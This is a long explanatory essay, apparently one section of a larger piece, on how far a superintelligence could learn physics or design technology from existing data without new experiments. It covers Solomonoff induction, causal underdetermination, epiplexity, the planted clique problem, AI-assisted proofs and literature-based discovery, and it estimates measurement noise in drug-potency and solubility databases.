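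In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a fine wire, placed lead balls of about 160 kilograms nearby, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Then he moved the heavy balls to the other side and measured how far the rod turned. titotal concludes that a superintelligence could make such discoveries much faster than people did, but would still need the experiments.

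### Light, grass and other clues

Several readers thought titotal had overlooked most of the evidence. A real video has shadows, reflections, a sky and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. A superintelligence might use these to work out where the light comes from and how it behaves. Some suggested it could then infer the laws of electromagnetism, which led Einstein to special relativity and then to general relativity. Others thought the existence of apples is a clue, because living things depend on chemistry, which depends on something like quantum mechanics.

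titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers at each point, for the brightness of the light through a red, a green and a blue filter. Many different mixtures of wavelengths give the same three numbers, so the camera has already thrown away most of the spectrum. He also revealed that the two pictures in his essay were computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who derived general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

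This trick shows that a superintelligence can't assume a picture comes from a physical scene, but it doesn't fairly test what a real photograph contains. The readers are probably right that a real photograph holds many more clues than the motion of the apple. Those clues may still be too weak to settle anything about gravity, and none of the readers estimated their strength.

### Considering a theory and establishing it

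Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration. For a Solomonoff reasoner, this is true before it sees the first video frame, because the method initially gives every computable theory some weight. The claim is interesting only if general relativity would rank near the top.

Data change the ranking through a simple rule:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

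The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other. For an apple falling near the ground, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than one part in a billion, so the ratio for any webcam video is practically 1 and the odds between the theories barely change. If general relativity took 100 more bits to write down, it would start at odds of about 10³⁰ to one against, and a million more frames would not noticeably improve them.

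How much longer Einstein's theory is than Newton's depends on what the reasoner finds simple. One reader suspected that the two would be about equally simple to a mind fully familiar with curved geometry. titotal answered that Newton's takes fewer symbols and less code. The reader objected that the code for calculating a law's consequences can be long even if the law is short, and that Solomonoff induction counts only the length of the law. (Strictly, it counts the length of a program that produces the data, however slowly that program runs.) titotal eventually agreed that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew all that Einstein knew about light and motion, but three frames of an apple would not provide that knowledge.

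An actual AI, however, would start with the whole of published physics, and titotal accepts that no real system would be as restricted as the one in the thought experiment. His calculations are strong evidence that a theory of gravity can't be extracted from three frames, but they provide little evidence about what a superintelligence could extract from millions of papers.

Having the right theory among the candidates is also useful, even before data can confirm it. Einstein predicted how much the Sun should bend starlight, about 1.75 arcseconds, before anyone had measured it, so astronomers knew what to look for during the eclipse of 1919. A reasoner that thinks of good hypotheses early can choose decisive tests, but it still needs the results to tell which hypothesis is right.

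### When perfect data are not enough

Much of the difficulty with the apples is noise, which a better instrument could reduce, but underdetermination can remain even with unlimited, perfect measurements.

Suppose two genes, X and Y, can each be on or off in any given cell of a tissue. One hypothesis is that X switches on at random in half of the cells and influences Y, so that Y is on in 80% of cells where X is on and 20% of cells where X is off. The other is that Y switches on at random in half of the cells and influences X in the same way. The table gives the share of cells that each hypothesis predicts.

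| Result | If X influences Y | If Y influences X |
|---|---|---|
| Both genes on | 40% | 40% |
| Only X on | 10% | 10% |
| Only Y on | 10% | 10% |
| Both genes off | 40% | 40% |
| Y on after someone forces X off | 20% | 50% |

The first four rows are identical. Someone who examined a trillion cells without error would know these percentages to many decimal places but still not know which gene influences the other. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the observations and the answer is zero. A preference for simplicity does not help either, because the two hypotheses are the same length and differ only in that the gene names are swapped.

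An experimenter can distinguish the two hypotheses with one intervention, by forcing X off in 100 cells and counting how many have Y on. The count should be around 20 if X influences Y and around 50 if it doesn't. Concluding that X influences Y whenever the count is below 35, and that it doesn't otherwise, gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand tries.

Alternatively, a third gene might influence both X and Y. Forcing X off would then leave Y at 50%, just as it would if Y influenced X. Forcing Y off in another batch of cells would distinguish these two cases, so two small experiments can separate three hypotheses that no amount of observation could.

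A reader of *That Alien Message* raised a similar objection, that learning about gravity requires dropping a rock and comparing it with one that nobody dropped. This is too strong as a general rule, because observation can sometimes distinguish between causes. For instance, if X always switches on an hour before Y, Y probably doesn't cause X. Experiments also happen by accident, as when a mutation disables X in some cells and has no other effect on Y. And biologists have been switching genes off on purpose and publishing the results for decades.

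New data can come from observation without an experiment. The first evidence for general relativity came from astronomical observations. Mercury's orbit was drifting by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted (titotal gives 38), and the eclipse measurements agreed with Einstein's prediction.

Some interventions don't help, either. titotal noted that the apple would fall in the same way if the camera were on a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate. Dropping more apples inside the ship would distinguish this from gravity only if the measurements were precise enough to detect that a planet's pull weakens with height, so it would be easier to look out of the window.

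### The claim about many possible universes

The commenter in the Bankless thread was right that even an AI with infinite computing power would be left with many possible universes. Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing power, and infinitely many programs are still consistent with any finite amount of data.

But the laws that fit the observations don't all deserve the same weight. A law that agrees with known physics until next Tuesday and then changes needs extra bits to specify the date and the change, and each of those bits halves its prior probability. Experiments can't rule out all such alternatives, because infinitely many of them would still fit the results of any finite number of experiments.

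The designer of a nanomachine, like a bridge builder, can succeed without knowing which of these universes is real, as long as the design works in most of those that remain likely. If the hypotheses under which a machine would fail have a combined probability of 1%, the machine has a 99% chance of working, even if the other 99% is spread over a million theories. Physicists have tested the quantum theory of electrons and light to many decimal places, so any plausible rival has to make almost the same predictions for ordinary matter.

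The claim that reasoning can't replace new data is much stronger for particular facts than for laws. Astronomers can estimate the size of a planet around another star, and sometimes what its atmosphere contains, from tiny changes in the star's light. They can't tell where its islands are, because the laws of physics allow any number of coastlines. An AI with infinite computing power could simulate them all and still could not identify the real one.

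Many facts in biology depend on historical accidents. Evolution could have produced different proteins, and immune systems vary from person to person because of accidents over millions of years. Where nobody has recorded the details, many possible worlds with identical laws remain, and a given virus may well behave differently in some of them. Nanomachines would involve fewer historical accidents, since all carbon-12 atoms are identical. The commenter used the argument about possible universes against nanotechnology, but it works better against designing things that have to function inside living bodies.

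## What computation can add when no new data come in

Solomonoff's ideal reasoner works out every consequence of its data, however much computation that takes. Information theory also ignores that computation. Mathematicians plainly learn something from proofs, or they wouldn't spend years looking for them. Yet by Shannon's measure, someone who knows the axioms (the basic assumptions that mathematicians start from) gains zero bits from a proof, because the theorem follows from them with certainty.

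Multiplication raises the same puzzle. The number 8,051 is the product of exactly one pair of primes, so anyone who knows the number has complete information about the primes in Shannon's sense. Most people would still need a few minutes to find 83 and 97. If the primes were random and had 500 digits each, their product would still determine them, but no published method would find them on any existing computer.

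### Measuring what a limited reasoner can learn

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the computer scientist Marc Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Take some data X and a time limit T, and consider every program that can predict the data within the limit. Each program gets a score, which is its own length in bits plus the number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The second number is small if the program predicts well. If P* is the program with the lowest total, then

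epiplexity: S_T(X) = length of P*

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

where P*(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks random. A record of coin tosses has plenty of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program beats guessing. The sequence 010101… has little of either.

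How much of the data counts as random depends on the observer's computing power. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long stream of bits. If a 128-bit key produces a million bits, the stream has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy. But for an observer with realistic computing power, it has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy, provided that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the inequality describes an observer who could try every key.

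Computation can also produce structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, here rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran random rows through 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens (the units of data such models read) for each rule.

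| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | High | Low |
| 54 | Reverses its own state if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally short. Under rule 15 the starting pattern slides along the row, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, because the rule produces small moving patterns that collide in regular ways, which a model can learn without simulating every step. In a related experiment, models with enough computing power eventually did better by working through the steps one at a time. The epiplexity then fell abruptly, because the rule takes much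 less space to describe than a catalogue of collisions.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. The rules and the learning procedure are both short, so by the classical measures the finished program contains hardly any information beyond them. Yet training took thousands of hours on specialised chips and produced megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of each piece. The trained program is far more useful than the rules to anyone who can't work all this out from the rules themselves.

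Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi's team trained some models on online chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position. It trained others with the final position first, so that they had to work out moves that led to it. The total Shannon information is the same in either order, but the second task was harder, and the models trained on it learned more structure. They later solved chess puzzles about as well as the first group and were better at judging which side was ahead.

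### What more computing leaves unknown

In another experiment with rule 30, the researchers ran rows of 32 cells through four steps but hid the first few cells of each starting row from the model. As training continued, the model's uncertainty about the result fell to one bit per hidden cell. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every possible combination. More computing could not reduce the uncertainty further, because the hidden cells were random and nothing else in the data revealed them.

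An unmeasured fact about a virus is like one of those hidden cells. Calculating what would follow from each possible value might produce a lot of epiplexity, but no evidence about which value is true. Likewise, if someone had given AlphaZero the wrong rule for how a knight moves, more practice would have improved its play under that rule without revealing the mistake.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that simulated data could have replaced all natural data if a large computer could have simulated the processes behind it. This is true only if the simulation starts from the actual state of the world, which people learn by measurement. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't measure usefulness, since a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

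### When data contain an answer that nobody can extract

Data can contain the answer to a question even when no fast method can find it. Theorists study this situation with the planted clique problem. In one example, there are a million people, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. Somebody then secretly picks a few dozen people and introduces them all to one another, creating a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone. The task is to detect the clique and find its members using only the list of who knows whom.

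Among n people, chance alone produces cliques of up to about 2 log₂ n members, as Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. For a million people this is about 40, though the formula slightly overestimates at this size and the largest accidental clique would probably have about 33 members. The probability of an accidental clique of 40 is below one in 10⁴², so if the list contains one, somebody almost certainly planted it. But there are about 10¹⁹² groups of 40 to check.

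A faster method is to count how many people each person knows. The typical number is 500,000, give or take 500. Belonging to a planted clique of 40 adds about 20 acquaintances, too few to stand out from the random variation. Belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500, and methods that combine weak evidence from the whole network can then find the group. The known fast algorithms therefore need a clique of roughly √n members, or about 1,000 here. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

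Work in 2026 has narrowed the gap but hasn't closed it. The best method with a running time close to n² dates from 2015 and finds cliques of at least about 0.61√n members, or 610 in a network of a million people. Kunisky and Mao found a method that lowers this minimum to 0.332√n, or about 330, and takes around n^2.37 steps. They can also find a clique of about 76 in n^4.2 steps, where earlier methods took n^5. For a million people, that reduces the work from about 10³⁰ steps to 10²⁵. The theorems concern very large networks, so these figures are only a guide. Each further halving of the clique size multiplies the number of steps by about a million. If the clique grows more slowly than √n as the network grows, no known algorithm remains fast.

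Nobody has proved that a better method is impossible, but theorists have shown that several broad families of algorithms fail on smaller cliques. Some trust the problem's difficulty enough to use it in cryptography. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026), Ghosal, Hair and colleagues designed an encryption scheme that relies partly on that difficulty.

Similar confidence about two other problems had proved wrong a month earlier. One, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other, APSP, is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and decades of work had never reduced either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm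 discovered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The new algorithm builds on one from 1982 and an algebraic identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The result is good evidence that an AI can find methods that experts have missed for 40 years, even though the components were already known. So far, the result makes little practical difference. With a million numbers, the lower exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, before counting overhead.

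The planted clique shows that data may be informative even if every analysis of them has failed. If no fast method of finding the clique exists, even a superintelligence would be unable to find it, but new data could help. Someone who learned the names of 20 members could find the other 20 almost at once by listing everybody who knows all of the first 20. On average, that list would include only about one outsider from the million people.

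### Proofs without measurements

In mathematics, a reasoner can sometimes get from a question to a confirmed answer without new data. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

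The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small piece of code called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, as the Hindustan Times explains in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others.

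A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separate checkers accepted the result. Andrew Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

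The hypothesis already followed from those axioms, so the proof added zero bits by Shannon's measure, although people had been unable to find it for 167 years.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (Nathan DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how quickly such fields are now moving. A public table lists the largest known networks for 126 combinations of the maximum number of links per point and the maximum number of steps between any two points. Its log shows 192 improvements between January and October 7, 2026, in 80 of the 126 entries. The surge coincides with the arrival of AI tools, though older records are incomplete and the timing doesn't prove that the tools caused it.

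OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open mathematical problems and published 722 of the resulting manuscripts in October. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium model. Most of the problems apparently remained unsolved, so complete information and a great deal of computing are still not enough to answer many questions.

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, says mathematics allows this speed because the problem, the proposed answers and the decisive test all fit inside a computer. The result of one attempt can guide the next within seconds. In laboratory science the decisive test is usually a measurement, and he points out that a model has no access to a measurement nobody has made.

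Axioms also contain no measurement error, because mathematicians choose them instead of observing them in nature. In September 2026, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to prove that the standard equations for the flow of fluids such as water can break down, with a smooth flow reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, because it is made of molecules and the equations stop describing it before that point. The proof settles a famous question about the equations, but people still have to measure how closely water follows them.

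Some questions about the physical world are more like mathematics, and a good enough simulation could answer them without an experiment. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without new measurements of them, but it learned from shapes that experimenters had measured over decades. We cannot infer from AI's success in mathematics how many of a weapon designer's or a nanotechnologist's questions could be answered by simulation alone.

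### Unnoticed conclusions in published work

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson studied the titles of papers and hypothesized that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. They have attacks, usually in the cold, in which small blood vessels narrow and their fingers turn white and numb. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains how he connected two sets of findings. Patients tended to have thick blood whose platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together easily, and fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both the thickness and the clumping.

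*EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such connections, adds a third link. Red blood cells in Raynaud's patients are less flexible than normal, and fish oil makes them more flexible. The fish oil papers Swanson found didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles.

Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes them as hidden in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. He also found an overlooked connection between magnesium and migraine. The evidence for each idea was already in print, but it had to be combined to reveal the connection.

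The published record was enough for Swanson to make a good guess that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's, but it took an experiment to discover which patients it helped. In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah compared fish oil with olive oil in a randomised trial of 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks during exposure to cold in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

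The same record also suggests a huge number of worse guesses. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible connections to Raynaud's by how many intermediate ideas they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more elaborate score based on mutual information put it 1,512th.

Better analysis can improve the ranking of candidates without new data. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a program to discard unhelpful intermediate ideas. Together with a filter for the type of concept, the program cut the number of intermediate ideas from 1,852 to 47 and moved fish oil from 128th place to 45th. A laboratory working down the improved list would still have to test 44 other candidates before fish oil, although a reasoner who understood the biology would probably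 skip most of them.

AI systems have also found overlooked results in raw measurements. In *Scaling Science*, Yuheng Ding (2026) describes how Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records for reactions that nobody had recognised at the time. Mass spectrometry identifies chemicals by the masses of their molecules and fragments. The team confirmed several of the candidate reactions with further experiments. This was possible because the instruments had recorded everything in the sample, including products that the original chemists weren't looking for.

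In another case that Ding describes, a model learned from a laboratory's old records of attempts to make crystalline materials in hot water under pressure, including the failures. The conditions it recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose. This is a useful improvement from existing data, but the chemists were already doing quite well without the model.

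It is less clear whether a machine could keep making such discoveries indefinitely. *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that arranges concepts into a network and looks for new connections. On 100 open-ended questions about materials and mechanics, it scored 40–65% better than the models it was based on, and its ideas were two to three times as varied.

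The researchers then let the system keep expanding its network, for as many as 2,000 iterations according to DeBardeleben. After a few hundred, the system was still adding concepts and connecting distant ones, but the new concepts no longer took the network farther from its starting point. DeBardeleben suggests that a new starting point or an experiment may at some point be more useful than another iteration.

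This evidence comes from one system, and a more capable one might reach ideas farther from familiar ones. The distances are also based on numerical representations of the concepts' meanings, so they don't measure whether an idea is true or useful. Fish oil and Raynaud's disease were both familiar subjects in 1986, and a machine that considered only familiar subjects could still have connected them.

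## How noisy the existing scientific record is

Swanson's method of combining published findings works only if the findings are roughly right. The second premise of the argument is that existing data are too noisy or incomplete to settle how to build a new technology. Nobody has measured the noise in the whole scientific record, but chemists have estimated it for particular kinds of measurement, such as how strongly a drug candidate acts on its target or how much of a substance will dissolve in a liquid. They did this by looking for cases where two laboratories measured the same thing. An AI that designed anything chemical from the published record would rely on many such routine measurements.

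### The best score a perfect model can get

Researchers often judge a dataset by training a model on part of it and testing how well the model predicts the rest. A common score is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions ÷ variance of the measurements)

A model that predicts every measurement exactly scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. But if the measurements are noisy, even a model that knew every true value would not score 1. Its predictions would miss each measurement by exactly that measurement's noise, so its mean squared error would equal the variance of the noise. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, used this to estimate the highest score anyone should expect:

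highest R² ≈ 1 − (variance of the noise ÷ variance of the measurements)

If the noise is typically 0.5 and the measurements have a spread of 1.0, the ceiling on a model's score is 1 − 0.25/1, or 0.75. A model with that score could predict every true value correctly and lose the remaining 0.25 entirely to errors in the measurements used to test it. Noise in the test measurements therefore limits a model's score, but not how accurately it can predict the true values. This is easy to forget because researchers usually have only the noisy measurements to compare a model with.

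The formula assumes that the errors are random and follow a bell curve, and that the model has all the information that determines the true value. The ceiling depends heavily on how varied the items are. With the same noise but a spread of only 0.6, it drops to 0.31.

A model can predict an experiment's result better than a repeat of the experiment would, because the repeat has noise of its own. In the first example, a repeat would score only 0.5. Other researchers had set the ceiling lower because they assumed that no model could predict better than a repeat. In simulations, models that Li's team trained on noisy data scored above that lower ceiling.

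They also tried the formula on 5,343 enzymes, predicting the temperature at which each one works best. The noise was 7.84 °C and the spread 16.32 °C, which gives a ceiling of 0.77. Their first models used only the enzymes' protein sequences, and the best scored 0.42. Noise accounted for 0.23 of the 0.58 shortfall from a perfect score, and something else accounted for the rest. Adding the temperature at which each enzyme's organism grows raised the score to 0.56, even though the team knew this for only about half the enzymes. Removing doubtful measurements as well raised it to 0.61. In a simulation where the model had only two of the ten relevant facts about each item, discarding the noisiest data did not help.

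### Drug potency

Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, searched ChEMBL, a large public database of published drug tests, for compounds that researchers had tested more than once against the same protein. Some of the tests gave an IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response such as an enzyme's activity. Others gave a Ki, which measures how tightly the compound binds. The table shows how often two results for the same compound and protein disagreed. Landrum and Riniker regarded a twofold difference as ordinary experimental error.

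| Measure | Which tests they compared | More than a factor of 2 apart | More than a factor of 10 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50 | Nearly all | 64% | 27% |
| IC50 | Only those with matching records | 48% | 13% |
| Ki | Nearly all | 67% | 30% |
| Ki | Only those with matching records | 69% | 32% |
| Ki | Matching records, without a suspect group | 58% | 25% |

These are large disagreements, and reducing them was expensive. The stricter selection for IC50 discarded almost 99% of the data.

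Some of the disagreement isn't noise at all. Many compounds work by competing with an enzyme's normal target, called its substrate, so it takes more of the compound to halve the activity when more substrate is present. In the simplest case,

IC50 = Ki × (1 + S/Km)

where S is the concentration of the substrate and Km is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. Take a compound with a Ki of 10 nanomolar. A laboratory that sets S equal to Km will find an IC50 of 20, and one that uses ten times as much substrate will find 110. Both are correct, and anybody who knows the two concentrations can convert one result into the other. If the laboratories didn't report them, the conversion is impossible, and an analyst who combines the results will see what looks like a large random error.

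In principle Ki doesn't depend on the substrate, so Landrum and Riniker expected Ki values to agree better and were surprised when they didn't. Part of the disagreement came from 32 tests of one human enzyme, in papers that shared an author and sometimes gave conflicting results for the same compounds. The papers did not contain enough information to explain the conflicts. Removing 239 tests that overlapped with this group improved the agreement but left only 115 compounds to compare.

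Unit errors are easier to deal with. If two published values differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, somebody probably confused the units when copying the number. Landrum and Riniker's program removes such pairs automatically, and an AI that had read the original papers could often work out which value was right.

In *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality*, Schiebroek, Landrum and Riniker (2026), from the same group, tested whether cleaner data lead to better predictions. They trained models to predict each of 422 sets of results from other tests of the same protein. Some models learned only from tests with matching records. Others learned from tests under mixed conditions, which gave them roughly twice as much data with slightly more disagreement. The two groups of models did not differ meaningfully in accuracy.

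This is some evidence against the Bankless commenter's advice that an AI should throw away nearly all published biology and start again, but it is fairly weak because the two kinds of training data were almost equally noisy. Laboratories had also left many fields in their records blank, so tests that appeared to match may have used different conditions. *CAPRICHO* describes a newer tool for preparing ChEMBL data that flags doubtful entries instead of requiring an exact match across ten fields, which leaves too little data to be useful.

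All the models in the 2026 comparison predicted poorly, and noise in the test results probably wasn't the main reason. Each set of test results came from a single test in a single paper, where results usually repeat to within about a factor of two. But the models had little relevant data to learn from. Their training sets were small, and the compounds in each test set closely resembled one another and differed from the training compounds.

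Some information is lost before it reaches a database. To measure potency, a laboratory typically records the response at several doses, fits a curve and reports one number from the curve. That number alone doesn't show how well the curve fits. Bellamy, Dickhaut and King (2025), in *Improved Machine Learning Predictions of EC50s Using Uncertainty Estimation from Dose–Response Data*, used the original responses to measure how well each curve fitted, and gave the poor fits less weight. On 31 of 40 datasets, at least one of their four methods was significantly better than a standard model, and the largest reduction in error was 22%. The improvement needed no new experiments, but it was possible only because somebody had kept the responses.

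### Solubility

Solubility is the best example of how much depends on the estimate of noise, because two teams have drawn opposite conclusions from largely the same database. Chemists usually express solubility in log units, where one unit is a factor of ten. They measure a model's error as the root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

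Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, trained two models to predict how well substances dissolve in organic liquids such as alcohol. On one test set of substances the models had not seen, both had an error of 0.83 log units, compared with 1.43 for the best earlier model. To estimate the noise, the team compared measurements of 34 solutions that appeared in more than one source. These involved only 8 dissolved substances, and the sources differed by 0.75 log units, or a factor of 5.6. Accuracy on this test set also stopped improving after about 500 training experiments, although thousands were available. The team concluded that their models were close to the noise limit and that nobody could detect further progress without better test data.

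Two models that represent molecules in different ways agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the test measurements. The correlation was 0.81 between the models and about 0.65 between each model and the measurements. This could be because both models were near the truth and the measurements were scattered around it, or because both models had learned the same mistakes from the same training data.

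Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *SC3*. After removing copied values and sources they judged unreliable from a later version of the database, they found 481 combinations of substance and liquid with at least two independent sources. The average gap between sources was only 0.106 log units, a factor of about 1.3. For half of the combinations, the gap was at most 0.046 log units, or about 11%. A small number of very large disagreements had made typical measurements look much noisier than they were.

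The team then tested 31 models. The best had an error of 0.56 log units, about five times the average gap. They trained several models on increasing amounts of data and fitted a curve to each model's errors. The curves levelled off between 0.28 and 0.77 log units above the noise, which implies that even unlimited data of the same kind would not reduce the errors to the noise level. Ramani and colleagues attributed the remaining error to how the models represent molecules.

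| | Attia and colleagues | Ramani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to estimate the noise | 34 solutions, 8 substances | 481 combinations of substance and liquid |
| Root-mean-square gap between sources | 0.75 | 0.18, or 0.36 with unreliable sources included |
| Error of the best model | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Why progress levels off | Noise in the test data | How models describe molecules |

The factor of five compares two different measures, an average gap (0.106) and a root-mean-square error (0.56). The root-mean-square gap between sources is 0.18, and it doubles if the unreliable sources are included. Ramani's team judged reliability partly by how far a source's values lay from everyone else's, so removing the worst sources was certain to reduce the gap. But they tested their models against the average of the remaining sources, which should be less noisy than any one of them. They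 estimate that the root-mean-square noise in these averages is about 0.10. The models' errors are therefore still well above the noise, at least for the cleaned data.

The figure of 0.75 may also be too high for the error in a single measurement. If it is the typical gap between two measurements, it includes the errors of both. If those errors are independent and equal in size, each measurement would typically be off by 0.75/√2, or 0.53 log units, and a perfect model would show the same error when tested against them.

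The difference matters because the noise determines how good the model really is. When the model's errors are independent of the errors in the test data,

(true error)² = (measured error)² − (noise)²

If a model's measured error is 0.83 log units, its true error would be 0.36 if the noise in the test data were 0.75, and 0.64 if the noise were 0.53. If the test data were as clean as a typical source in the SC3 collection, the noise would be about 0.13 and the true error 0.82. A model with this score could therefore be typically wrong by a factor of 2.3 or by a factor of 6.6.

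The 0.75 comes from only 8 substances, so a single bad source could have produced most of it. The SC3 estimate of typical noise rests on far more cases. Attia and colleagues may still be right that their own test data were too noisy to reveal further progress. Chemists have not settled on one figure. *DISSOLVR* (2026), another paper from Ramani's group, uses the older estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 log units and calls scores beyond it physically implausible. It also describes the estimate as an upper bound on the true noise, which would make scores beyond it plausible.

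Ramani and colleagues' explanation for the remaining error is less secure than their estimate of the noise. Their training data contain about 61,000 measurements but only 1,144 dissolved substances, so measuring new substances might help more than their curves suggest. They also found that models improved when first trained on about a million solubility-related energies that other researchers had calculated by computer. With only 5% of the laboratory data, such a model did as well as an ordinary one with 5 to 20 times as much. At least some of what the models lacked could therefore be supplied without new measurements.

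None of these comparisons can detect an error that every laboratory shares. Attia and colleagues note that errors in solubility are typically systematic, because the solid a chemist tests may have the wrong crystal structure or contain water or impurities. They also cite a trial in which twelve laboratories used standardised materials and methods, but differences in how they analysed their data alone produced a spread of up to 0.74 log units. An AI could remove that kind of disagreement by analysing all the readings the same way, if the laboratories had published them.

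### Models that are more accurate than their data

A model can be more accurate than the measurements it learned from, although Schiebroek and colleagues repeat the common claim that it can't. Suppose 100 points lie along a straight line, and each measurement of a point's height has a random error of about 1. If an analyst fits a line to the measurements, its typical error at those points will be about 0.14, because every measurement helps to determine where the line goes. Averaging repeated readings of one quantity reduces error for the same reason, though here each point is measured only once.

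Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, tested how noise in data affects a model's measured error. They used eight chemical datasets, ranging from calculated molecular energies to doses that kill laboratory animals. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the values, trained models on the noisy values, and tested each model against both the noisy values and the original ones. For one common type of model and a set of molecular energies, each extra unit of noise raised the error by 0.79 when measured against the noisy values, but by only 0.09 when measured against the originals.

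Noise in the test values adds to the measured error of any model, so the models naturally looked worse against noisy values. The small rise in true error is more informative, because it means the noise in the training data had little effect on the models' predictions. That result is less impressive for some of the toxicity data, where the models were hardly better than predicting the average and so had little accuracy to lose.

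A model is more accurate than its data only when its true error is smaller than the noise, for example when the measurements are typically off by 1.0 and the model by 0.6. But anyone who tests that model against the measurements will find an error of √(1.0² + 0.6²), or 1.17, and may conclude that it is less accurate than the data. Kolmar and Grulke could distinguish true error from measured error only because they had added the noise themselves. They also had to treat the original values as true, although those contained errors too. And they added only random noise, whereas a model trained on measurements that share an error will learn that error.

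Attia's team found two published sources that gave very different solubilities for the compound N-acetylglycine in the solvent acetonitrile. Their model, which had not trained on that compound, agreed well with one of them. That doesn't prove which source was right, but a chemist could use the agreement to decide which measurement to check first.

*Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) reports that models trained on partly wrong labels often still give the right answers, and sometimes do better than models trained on correct labels. It attributes this to the main patterns in a network's weights, which hardly change unless a large share of the labels are wrong. This result is less surprising given that the majority label among 25 similar examples is right about 98% of the time even if 30% of labels are wrong at random.

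An AI could probably apply this method to much of the scientific record, comparing every published value with thousands of related ones. Random noise is therefore less of an obstacle than the disagreements between laboratories suggest. But the method needs many related measurements that follow a regular pattern. It works badly for an isolated fact, such as an unusual property of one virus, because a model that ignores odd values as noise will also ignore true ones.

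### What reanalysis cannot repair

Suppose a hundred laboratories test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an effect by luck. If only the laboratories that saw an effect publish, the record will contain about five successes and no failures. A reader who knows that journals prefer positive results can trust the five papers less, but can't tell from them whether there were 95 unpublished failures or none.

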